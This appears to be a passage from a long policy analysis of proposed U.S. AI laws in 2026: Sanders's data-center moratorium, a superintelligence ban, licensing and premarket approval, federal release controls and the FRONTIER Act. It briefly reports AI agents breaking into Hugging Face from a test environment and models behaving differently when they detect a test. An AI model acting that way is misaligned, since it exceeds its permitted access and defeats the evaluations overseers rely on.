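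Other findings quote calls to slow down, including the 2023 pause letter and a later statement, backed by Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, in favor of prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it. Sanders also cites Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who said they would favor a slowdown if other countries joined. That condition weakens their support for the bill, which would start the American moratorium whether or not other countries joined.

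The ban covers new AI data centers and upgrades to existing ones. Projects under construction would also have to stop, because work may not "commence or proceed". A site counts as an AI data center if someone uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also counts if its power capacity exceeds 20 megawatts and it either cools its hardware with liquid or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack.

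Twenty megawatts is small by the industry's standards, only 2 percent of the capacity of the one-gigawatt sites that the largest companies now want. An Nvidia rack with 72 AI chips draws about 120 kilowatts, so 20 megawatts could run about 167 racks, or 12,000 chips, and somewhat fewer because cooling also uses power. That is about three times as many chips as the Swiss team used at its peak to train Apertus.

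The bill does not define "at scale" or set a minimum size for sites that qualify under that phrase, so the ban could extend to much smaller sites. A five-megawatt building that runs a chatbot for a million people might count. The bill also has no exemption for public owners, so it would probably stop New York from expanding Empire AI, which others on the left want to copy.

The bill doesn't define "upgrading" either. If the term includes replacing old chips with new ones, the bill would nearly freeze the country's AI computing power. If not, companies could keep adding computing power in their existing data centers.

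The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met all of these conditions and expressly ended it:

| What the laws must ensure | The concern behind it |
|---|---|
| Federal officials review and approve AI products before release | Threats to health, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity" |
| Policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares the companies' wealth | Lost wages and concentrated wealth |
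| New data centers don't raise utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment | Household costs and pollution |
| Affected communities can approve or reject each project | Local control |
| Data centers receive no government subsidy | Public money for rich companies |
| Data centers create union jobs with prevailing wages and apprenticeships | Labor standards |

Congress could end subsidies fairly easily, but it probably can't prevent all job displacement, so the moratorium might last forever if its conditions are taken literally. A later Congress could repeal it without meeting any of them, although a president who supported the moratorium could veto the repeal. The conditions are therefore better understood as an opening demand.

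The bill would also require the energy secretary to publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's finances, water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and jobs. The secretary could issue subpoenas and inspect sites. Opponents of the moratorium could still support this part, because towns could use the figures to check developers' promises.

Finally, the bill bans exports of chips, computers and networking equipment to countries without comparable laws if the equipment is for AI data centers or for training or running AI at scale. Comparable laws would have to cover everything from product approval to labor standards. Probably no country, not even an American ally, would qualify on the first day.

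### How Sanders came to warn of extinction

Sanders's concern about AI began with jobs. In October 2025, his staff published their estimate of 97 million lost jobs. The Independent later quoted him asking how people would feed their families if, as Bill Gates had predicted, they "won't be needed for most things". When he went to California in February 2026 to meet industry leaders, VTDigger (2026) reported that he was particularly interested in AI's effects on working people.

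By then Sanders had added other reasons. His February 23 statement, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, issued after Denver's mayor announced a local moratorium, began with land, water and electricity. He then cited the loss of tens of millions of jobs and experts' fear that AI could escape human control, and ended with the "billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" who were making these decisions. A month later, he described a threat to "the existence of the human race", according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*.

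Sanders sees oligarchy as the link between these concerns. In his account, a few owners collect the profits while workers lose wages, people living near data centers pay higher electricity bills, and everyone bears the risk of catastrophe. He can therefore take extinction warnings seriously without trusting the executives who make them. His bill also poses a problem for critics who think such warnings distract from present harms, because he uses the warnings to demand action on those harms.

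Ocasio-Cortez emphasizes harms that have already happened. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, she cites surveillance by immigration agents, sexual deepfakes and rising electric bills, then demands a response to "the existential harm AI poses to our society". She seems to mean damage to privacy and democracy more than human extinction.

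After the July 2026 break-ins, Sanders shifted his focus from data centers to AI models. In August, he told Sam Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg to "stop building machines that humans cannot control" (Washington Examiner, *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development*, 2026). When he and Representative Greg Casar announced their proposed superintelligence ban on September 3, they pointed out that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover what its agents were doing (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

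*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, gives the bill's two definitions of superintelligence. One covers systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and the other covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The first definition might already fit some models on the market, depending on how broad the range has to be. Some AI lab employees support the bill anyway. Fortune's *It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher, who said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

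In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency". He acknowledged that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). He plans to revive the superintelligence bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

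### Congress and the towns

The moratorium bill has made almost no progress. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) showed no Senate cosponsors in April, and LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists no Senate action after the bill went to the Commerce Committee. The House version, which Ocasio-Cortez introduced in June, has nine cosponsors, according to U.S. Congress records.

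Congress has focused more on electricity bills. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill on who pays for data centers' energy infrastructure. According to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*, Senate Democrats blocked it because it only required state regulators to consider making companies pay. *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that in November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a larger energy bill with a firmer version of that requirement.

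Moratoriums have had far more success outside Washington. Sanders's office counted more than 100 local moratoriums by March 2026. Thibault (2026) reported in *New York contractors decry state’s data center moratorium, the nation’s first* that Governor Kathy Hochul of New York imposed the first statewide moratorium in July, halting new permits until the state had written rules for the largest sites.

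*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counts 41 local measures that voters in ten states considered on November 3. Voters backed restrictions in all but one. Other trackers counted up to 47 measures. Four Ohio cities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned data centers outright. One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

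The election may also help the federal bill. *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, an analysis by Slade, Stockton and colleagues for the advocacy group More Perfect Union, found that at least 47 winning congressional candidates had campaigned on a federal moratorium. That is nearly five times the number of House members who put their names to Ocasio-Cortez's bill, though a campaign promise is a weaker commitment than a vote.

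Local bans have barely slowed the industry so far. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, more than 300 bans had delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027. After delays at their biggest sites, OpenAI and Anthropic were also looking for smaller projects of 20 to 30 megawatts. Some of those would fit under the 25-megawatt limit in the four Ohio cities, but Sanders's bill would stop them.

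Many opponents of data centers also want less than Sanders does. Slade and colleagues cite a Gallup poll in which 72 percent of respondents mentioned the environment or quality of life. A company that paid for its own power and built a quieter site might satisfy many opponents without making its models safer. Sanders's bill guards against this by requiring Congress to meet every condition together, but voters could still lose interest once their electricity bills fall.

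### Would the work move abroad?

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called a moratorium "idiocy" that would let China move faster. Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, reported that Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with Trump's interior secretary that it would amount to waving a "surrender flag".

The sponsors reply that the export ban would stop a global race. The ban would work fairly well against an American company that wants to build in Canada or the Persian Gulf with Nvidia's chips, since American export law can reach many chips made abroad with American technology. It would work much less well against China, which makes its own AI chips and already faces limits on American ones. The United States wouldn't lose its lead immediately, because Chinese companies have fewer and weaker chips and existing American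 data centers would keep running, but a moratorium with no end date would give China years to catch up.

Someone who expects superintelligence to escape control may reply that there is no advantage in building it first. But on that view a Chinese superintelligence would be just as dangerous, and an American moratorium wouldn't prevent it. The September bill is better on this point because it would make international agreements against superintelligence official American policy. The export ban might give American negotiators something to offer, but it would also hurt friendly countries. Switzerland, for example, might be unable to buy the Nvidia chips it needs for a successor to Apertus.

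### Who gains from scarcity?

If a moratorium freezes the supply of data centers while demand grows, the price of existing computing capacity rises. Suppose a cloud company rents out a million AI chips for 8,000 hours a year each, and a moratorium pushes the price from $3 an hour to $5. The company would take in an extra $16 billion a year without building anything. Startups and universities would pay the higher price, and a new cloud company couldn't enter the market to undercut it. Oklahoma's licensing of ice companies raised the same problem because it could keep new competitors out.

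The industry also makes a version of this argument. Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition, its trade group, said that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The industry's opposition suggests that data-center owners expect to lose more from canceled growth than they would gain from higher prices. That is plausible for OpenAI, which needs more computing power, but less plausible for a cloud company that already has plenty.

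The sponsors come closest to addressing this problem by requiring that the public share in AI's wealth. But that condition applies to the law that ends the moratorium, so data center owners could keep the extra profit while the moratorium lasted. A temporary tax on higher rental prices, or a rule reserving some computing time for small developers, would address the problem directly, but the bill has neither. Antimonopolists should insist on one of them before supporting the bill.

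### The split among unions

Construction unions have the most to lose from a moratorium. Data centers account for at least half the hours that members of Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers work around Washington, D.C., a spokesperson told the Associated Press (via WTOP). The local's members worked 28 million hours in 2025, twice as many as a decade earlier, according to The Iola Register's *Why electricians love data centers. And you should, too*. Half of those hours equals about 7,000 full-time jobs, and an experienced electrician earns $62 an hour plus $30 in benefits. Some maintenance work could continue, but apprentices who joined to build new sites would be short of work.

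These unions have started to punish Democrats who favor moratoriums. A steamfitters' local in the Washington area warned candidates who oppose data centers not to expect its endorsement, and a Kansas union endorsed a Republican for governor, according to Townhall's *Even Unions Are Recognizing That AI Data Centers Are America’s Future* (2026).

Unions whose members don't build data centers see mainly the costs. In July the Huron Valley Area Labor Federation, an AFL-CIO body representing more than 22,000 workers in Michigan, called for a moratorium on large data centers. Its president, Ian Robinson, said most members get no benefit from construction but "sure as hell pay the cost", according to WEMU's *Huron Valley Area Labor Federation calls for data center moratorium* (2026). The organizer Stephen Lerner made the case nationally in the essay *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against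 Data Centers* (Portside, 2026).

The bill offers construction workers better jobs after the moratorium, with prevailing wages, registered apprenticeships and project labor agreements, which set terms for everyone on a site. Those jobs would do little to help an electrician pay rent during the moratorium, and the bill provides no money for lost work. *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession* (Bolt, 2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall, reports that Sanders has acknowledged the risk of a recession and blamed the technology companies for ignoring the consequences. Even if he is right to blame them, workers would still need help. Congress could pair a moratorium with spending on power line construction, which employs many of the same trades.

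Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests that the construction unions could use the public's hostility to make demands on safety, job protection and profits. They have leverage because a company in a hurry can't easily replace thousands of trained electricians. They could bargain over how companies build without asking Congress to stop construction, but they would have to risk some of the best work they have had in decades.

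### Does the remedy fit the danger?

A construction ban is only loosely connected to most of the harms Sanders lists. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on existing computers. Employers could keep replacing clerks with models already on sale. Requiring companies to pay for grid upgrades would protect households more directly than a ban. A moratorium wouldn't stop laboratories from developing more dangerous models either. They could shift computers from serving customers to training, and better methods would let them do more with the same chips.

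The sponsors can answer that the moratorium is meant as leverage, just as workers striking over pensions stop a production line that didn't cause the dispute. Sanders says the pause would give the country "time to understand the risks". It might, if better models continue to need much more computing power, because laboratories would eventually run short of it. But nobody knows how soon that would happen, and the economic damage would start immediately.

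His September bill addresses the danger more directly because it would pause the development of advanced models wherever companies train them, but it is harder to enforce. Inspectors can find a large construction site in a satellite photograph, whereas a forbidden training run may look from outside like any other work on the same machines. Limits on data centers could therefore help enforce limits on models if they covered the right sites. A bill written for that purpose would define "at scale", exempt small and public computers, and let a large site open once its owner agreed to inspections of the training done there.

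## Licensing and premarket approval of AI models

Sanders's data-center moratorium would last until Congress required federal approval of AI products before release, and the bill he proposed with Casar would also require approval of advanced models. Others who distrust AI companies just as much oppose licensing because they expect the biggest companies to shape the rules and use them to keep out rivals. A licensing law could restrain the companies or protect the biggest ones from competition, depending on what needs a license, how hard the license is to get and who grants it.

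### Companies, models and uses

Suppose a city buys software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, and a contractor built it on a large laboratory's general-purpose model. The government could require a license for the laboratory, the model or the finished software.

| What needs a license | What the regulator would ask | Existing comparison | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory | Does it have good security and a record of obeying the law? | A bank charter | A dangerous model from a well-run company |
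| The general-purpose model | Can it help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon? | Approval of a new aircraft design | Mistakes that appear only in a particular job |
| The call-ranking software | Does it rank calls correctly, including those from people with strong accents? | FDA review of medical devices that use AI | A model that thieves steal before anyone puts it to use |

A government can combine these licenses, as the United States does in aviation, where the airline, the aircraft design and the pilot all need approval.

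License conditions can range from a formality to a near ban. If any company can get a license by filling in a form, the government mainly learns who is building what. A license that requires proof of safety may be impossible to get. Conditions can also target monopoly rather than danger. For example, a cloud company's license could require it to serve rival AI developers on equal terms.

### Three reasons to restrict entry

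Congress has limited entry to other industries for three main reasons, according to Sitaraman and Narechania's *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The first is safety, which is why pilots and nuclear plants need licenses. In AI, a regulator could check whether models and the applications built on them work, and whether they are dangerous or biased. Rules could require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. They could also require applications to register with the model or cloud they use, so that officials could trace the source of a problem.

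The second reason is to prevent wasteful competition. Railroads once built rival lines at enormous cost, then cut prices until they went bankrupt or merged. Sitaraman and Narechania think the same could happen to companies that build AI models. If two companies each spend $1 billion on nearly identical models, competition may push the price down to the cost of answering each question, and neither will recover its billion. A regulator could prevent this by licensing only one of them, but that company would then have a monopoly, so the regulator would have to control its prices. Oklahoma restricted the sale of ice on similar grounds. A regulator who had applied the idea to AI in 2021 might have denied a license to Anthropic, which started that year.

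The third reason is universal service. Electricity costs less to deliver in a city than in the countryside, so companies would compete for city customers and neglect farms. A license can limit competition in return for a duty to serve everyone at similar prices. This matters less for AI, since a chatbot costs about the same to deliver to a farm as to an apartment, but it could matter for languages with few speakers. A company that had to support Navajo at its ordinary price might lose English speakers to a cheaper rival that didn't support it, though a public model could serve Navajo speakers without limiting competition.

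Safety is therefore the best of the three reasons to license AI. It is also the one that the *Zero Trust* framework develops furthest.

### Who has to prove what

Accountable Tech and its partners would make companies show, at each stage of an AI system's life, that it is not harmful. Under most existing law, a regulator or a victim has to show that a product did harm. Before release, a company would have to document the harms it could reasonably foresee, explain how it would reduce them, and show that the system works as advertised. Regulators could demand changes or more tests. After approval, a version of the documents would go into a public federal database.

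The burden of proof determines what happens when there is little evidence. Suppose the contractor tries its call-ranking software on 300 past emergencies and finds no serious mistakes. By a common statistical rule, the true rate of serious mistakes could be as high as 1 percent, or ten a day in a city that gets 1,000 calls daily. Under most current law, the contractor could sell the software anyway, and the city would discover the error rate by using it. If the contractor had the burden of proof, it would have to keep testing. After 3,000 tests without a serious mistake, it could say with the same confidence that the rate was no more than 0.1 percent.

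Testing works much less well for rare catastrophes. Showing that a disaster would occur less than once in a million uses would take about three million tests without one, even if testers knew which situations to try. A law that required literal proof of harmlessness would therefore amount to a ban on frontier models. People who want a ban may accept that, but anyone else has to say how much risk is acceptable.

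The framework does not settle who should grant approval. Accountable Tech and its partners write that they are "not necessarily" calling for an FDA for AI, and they list executives' requests for a new agency among the industry's delaying tactics. Their suspicion is understandable, because a new agency might take years to hire staff and write rules while the companies kept releasing products. But existing agencies would also need new staff, and in most cases new powers, to approve AI systems.

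In July 2023, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, proposed licensing companies rather than products. Their Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act would have created a bipartisan commission to license and police the largest technology platforms, such as Google, Meta and Amazon. The commission could have revoked a license for repeated and serious lawbreaking. The bill expired without a vote when that Congress ended in January 2025.

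The Warren-Graham bill would have required licenses only for dominant platforms. That would have spared startups, but it also would have let a young laboratory with a dangerous model operate without a license. The threat of revocation might not have been credible either. Taking away Google's license would punish everyone who relies on its search engine and email, so the commission would probably have relied on smaller penalties. The bill is therefore better suited to the abuses of established platforms than to the dangers of a particular model.

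### OpenAI's request

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the best-known call for AI licensing in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the license. He also wanted independent audits and tests of whether a model had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself, according to the testimony in AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). Some of OpenAI's critics want much the same conditions, but many on the left heard an industry leader asking the government to decide who could compete with his company.

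In 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". His reversal complicates the theory that licensing would benefit OpenAI, though the company's interests may simply have changed. It was well ahead in 2023, but by 2025 a delay might have helped its competitors, including Chinese ones.

The cost of approval is a better reason to doubt licensing than Altman's early support for it. Suppose getting a model approved costs $10 million. That is half the annual budget of a developer with $20 million and 0.1 percent of the budget of one with $10 billion. If the review takes six months, the small developer will spend the other half of its budget on salaries and computers while it waits, and run out of money before it has anything to sell. The large one can fund itself by selling its existing products.

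Antimonopolists share this objection with free-market writers such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who warned that an "FDA for algorithms" would lead to technological stagnation. But the free-market writers want fewer rules of any kind, while antimonopolists mostly want rules that apply to the largest companies.

One solution is to exempt smaller models. A bill now in Congress applies only to developers that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. At the speed the Swiss team achieved with Apertus, and at $3 per chip-hour, a training run that size would cost about $270 million. The $20 million developer would be exempt. A $10 million approval would add less than 4 percent to the cost of the larger run, which probably would not deter a company that can afford it, but a long delay might.

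An exemption based on size can also miss dangerous systems. The AI Now Institute pointed out in 2024 that the same threshold, which the Biden administration used for reporting requirements, excluded every model then in operation. The largest models have since passed it, but a smaller model built for hacking could do a lot of damage. A regulator could address this by testing some smaller models at public expense, though the tests would still take up their developers' time.

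### Captured regulators

Regulatory capture is harder to prevent than high fees, because a regulator needs money and expertise that the industry has. Company fees funded about 65 percent of the FDA's work, according to a 2022 estimate that the AI Now Institute cites. The agency negotiates these fees with drug companies every five years and reports to them on how it spends the money. Scott Gottlieb joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing his resignation as head of the FDA.

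A regulator that tests large AI models would also need a lot of computing power, and the main suppliers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sell AI products that it would have to judge. Public computers, like those the left wants for researchers, would make the regulator less dependent on these companies. Funding it through a fixed tax on developers, which they couldn't renegotiate, would be safer than relying on fees.

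Capture does more damage when the regulator can keep competitors out. A captured licensing board could refuse to license Google's rivals, which would be worse than a captured FTC neglecting to sue Google. The FDA's record suggests that capture is a matter of degree, since drug companies complain about the agency constantly and it still rejects some of their products. However, Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak concede in their introduction to the study that drug regulation has hindered competition.

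### Lessons from drug approval

The AI Now Institute based its study partly on a workshop with former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and others. Many participants concluded that the United States did not need an FDA for AI, "at least not in that exact form". The institute neither endorsed nor rejected a new agency.

The FDA got its main powers after disasters. A medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and in 1938 Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before they sold a drug. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress also required evidence that drugs work. Companies couldn't sell a drug without this evidence, so they had a strong reason to do research they might otherwise have skipped. West and Kak think AI companies, which have little incentive to reveal how their systems work, might respond to a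 similar requirement in the same way.

For each drug, the FDA and the manufacturer agree on an end point, a measurable result that will count as success. A cancer trial, for example, might measure whether tumors shrink. A regulator could similarly tell the contractor that the call-ranking software will fail review unless it puts at least 99 percent of heart attacks in the most urgent category and does no worse for callers with strong accents.

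The base model underneath, a general-purpose model on which developers build applications, has no comparable end point. Other customers may use it to write advertisements, tutor children or look for security flaws, so nobody can list all its benefits and harms in advance. The AI Now Institute therefore finds that FDA-style approval suits applications better than base models. For base models, it suggests looking at financial regulation, which tries to stop one bank's failure from spreading to others. It also wants developers to document their models and training data, because a contractor can't test its own product properly without knowing what went into the model.

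The requirement to prove that a product works could be the most disruptive part of this approach. AI Now would require companies to explain what problem a system addresses and what good it does, counting benefits to society as well as profits. Debates over AI usually concern harm, but a hospital that buys useless software is worse off even if the software does no harm. The requirement would suit people who think the industry oversells its products, but it would be hard to apply to a chatbot whose maker makes no specific promises.

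Researchers disagree about whether premarket approval could work for frontier models. In a 2023 paper, Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, argued that governments could require a license to deploy these models widely, and potentially to develop them. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They noted that the product is hard to define when several companies shape it, that harm can spread beyond its users, and that experts know too little about some dangers to estimate their probability. They thought better tests and experience with other AI rules might solve some of these problems.

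These doubts apply mostly to a certificate that a model is safe. A regulator could take the more limited step of refusing any model that failed specific tests, for example by breaking into a simulated power company without help. Passing would not prove that a model was harmless. Some models also behave differently when they detect signs of a test, so a clean result would deserve less confidence than it does for a drug.

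Approval at release can also come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, so a rule about what companies may sell would not have stopped them. A license to train or test powerful models could have required stronger containment. Such a license would also give officials a say over work inside private laboratories, a larger power than the FDA's control over which drugs reach pharmacies.

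AI Now also warned that Congress would need to give any such agency explicit powers. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. In 2026 the Trump administration began to control the release of frontier models without a new law.

### The release controls of 2026

The administration acted after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional cybersecurity abilities, which could help both hackers and defenders. On June 2, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The order expressly did not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

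Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which forced the company to take them offline. Export controls normally govern what leaves the country, but a company can't easily keep every foreigner from using a public online model, which may be why Americans lost access too.

The next company was OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes these events and argues that a program isn't really voluntary if the government punishes companies that don't cooperate.

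The administration disputed that description. In July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials were dictating which companies and organizations could use the newest models. A White House official replied that the White House did not provide approvals for private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished version of the story. The official may have been correct in a narrow legal sense, since OpenAI had agreed to a request. But a company is likely to agree to such a request when it has just seen the government take a competitor's best models offline.

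The administration was concerned about hacking, and in July it set up a clearinghouse with private companies to deal with software vulnerabilities. It makes sense to let hospitals and power plants fix flaws in their software before criminals get a model that can find them. Trump was not acting on fears of extinction, and in September he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

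Anthropic and OpenAI were already restricting early access through Project Glasswing and Daybreak. The companies chose the participants, who often included major business customers. A small town's water utility may need early protection as much as a bank does, but it is a much less valuable customer. Someone who distrusts AI companies therefore has little reason to want the choice simply returned to the companies.

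### Permission in secret

In an analysis for the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party, Adam Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he objects that the president took the power to restrict models without clear authority from Congress and used it in near-total secrecy. The administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in early August but did not publish it.

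Secrecy makes favoritism easy to hide. In one of Conner's hypothetical cases, the administration treats the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" and gives it the latest models before an election, while the Democratic committee has to wait. In another, the president holds back one company's model but lets a competitor in which his family has invested release its own. Officials could also require changes to a model's political output before allowing its release. Conner offers no evidence that any of this has happened, but he argues that outsiders might never find out if it did.

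The worry is more concrete in Anthropic's case because the Defense Department had been trying since February to label the company a "supply chain risk", in the dispute that began over Anthropic's safeguards. The Commerce Department may have restricted Anthropic's models only because they were dangerous, but without published standards, no one outside the government can tell whether it would have treated a company not involved in such a dispute the same way.

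In October, the administration's framework was still secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that it was unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework lacked the public standards that supporters of licensing wanted. It also created the entry barrier that critics feared, because secret rules are especially hard on newcomers. OpenAI can ask officials what they want, but a startup may not know that its next model needs clearance until officials contact it.

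### Limits on the president's power

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to hold hearings and pass a law setting clear requirements for frontier models. That law might let the president temporarily restrict models, including those with open weights. Any restriction would be subject to mandatory disclosure, court review, and perhaps an override by Congress.

Disclosure would be the easiest of these safeguards to design. The government can publish its standards, the name of the restricted model and the end date of the restriction without revealing details of security flaws that could help criminals. It could also list everyone with early access, which would be enough to expose the kind of favoritism in Conner's election example.

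Court review may be a weak check because a company has to sue to get it. OpenAI waited 12 days for its broad launch, and a lawsuit would have taken much longer and annoyed the officials who would review its next model. An automatic deadline would work better. For example, a restriction could end after 30 days unless the government persuaded a judge to extend it, presenting classified evidence in private if necessary. Judges often defer to the president on national security, but the government would at least have to give its reasons to someone outside the administration.

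An override by Congress would be even weaker. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an executive decision without sending the measure to the president. If he vetoed it, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to enact it. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, well short of the 290 and 67 they would need if everyone voted. A law could avoid this problem by making long restrictions expire unless Congress votes to continue them.

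### The Frontier Act

The Center for American Progress describes two bills introduced on July 23, 2026, as early attempts to address some of these issues. Neither would require approval for every new model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the more ambitious bill, the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the act covers developers that train models above the 10²⁶ threshold.

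These developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside reviews, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Larger and smaller developers would have different duties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This difference partly answers the objection about entry barriers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

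The bill requires licenses only for the organizations that review AI companies. A new under secretary of commerce would license these competing verifiers, and the government could revoke a license if a verifier's work proved inadequate. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this approach, argues that verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law. It also wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

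Companies could shop for lenient verifiers, much as banks shopped for generous credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Accountable Tech and its partners distrust audits by contractors for this reason and warn that such schemes strengthen industry leaders and burden small businesses. Revoking a license also comes too late to prevent harm if regulators discover the bad audit because of a disaster.

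An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how to reduce the problem. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Measuring pollution is much easier than judging whether an AI model could escape control, but the incentives are similar. The FRONTIER Act would be better if it had the government assign the verifiers.

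Some companies have already promised outside audits under the accord they signed with Trump in September. On December 3 they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord remains voluntary, but such commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. A company that skipped its audit could therefore find it harder to defend itself in a lawsuit.

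### State laws and the next Congress

Many people on the left were more concerned about the FRONTIER Act's effect on state laws. The original bill would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it would preserve general laws and rules for companies that use AI. Most civil-rights claims over hiring software would therefore probably survive.

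On November 19, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan announced that the revised federal law would override only state laws that protected people less. For example, if the federal law gave companies ten days to report an incident, a state could still require a report within three. Courts would find it harder to compare the federal law with a state law that required stricter audits of fewer companies. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1, and Trahan may proceed without him, according to Lau and colleagues.

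The FRONTIER Act is still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Representative Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to lead the committee from January, according to Keith (2026) in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*. The current Congress ends early that month, so any bill that hasn't passed by then will need to start again.

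The same deadline applies to the other bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. WLRN reports that it would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their systems, including by cutting off users. A shutdown requirement would not create a barrier like the $10 million approval, because a company could release its model without permission. But it would help only if someone notices the danger in time and the company still controls every copy of the model.

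Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would go further. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws. This would be risky for people who distrust both the companies and the president, because states could no longer act if the federal government ignored a dangerous model, and the administration whose secrecy the Center for American Progress condemned would hold the power to block models.

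Any law that limits Trump's control over releases will need his signature or a two-thirds vote to override his veto, and Senate Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 they normally need to end debate. The administration and much of the industry want a single national standard, so Democrats' best chance may be to offer to replace some state rules in return for public standards, deadlines on restrictions and court review. Groups such as EPIC, which have spent a year defending state laws, would have to decide whether those protections justified giving up some state rules.

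## Open weights and corporate power

Revoking a company's license works only while the company controls every copy of its model, and it loses that control once it publishes the weights. Some of the left's best-known critics of big technology companies have encouraged publication anyway, because it also weakens the company's control over who uses the model and at what price.

### Khan's case

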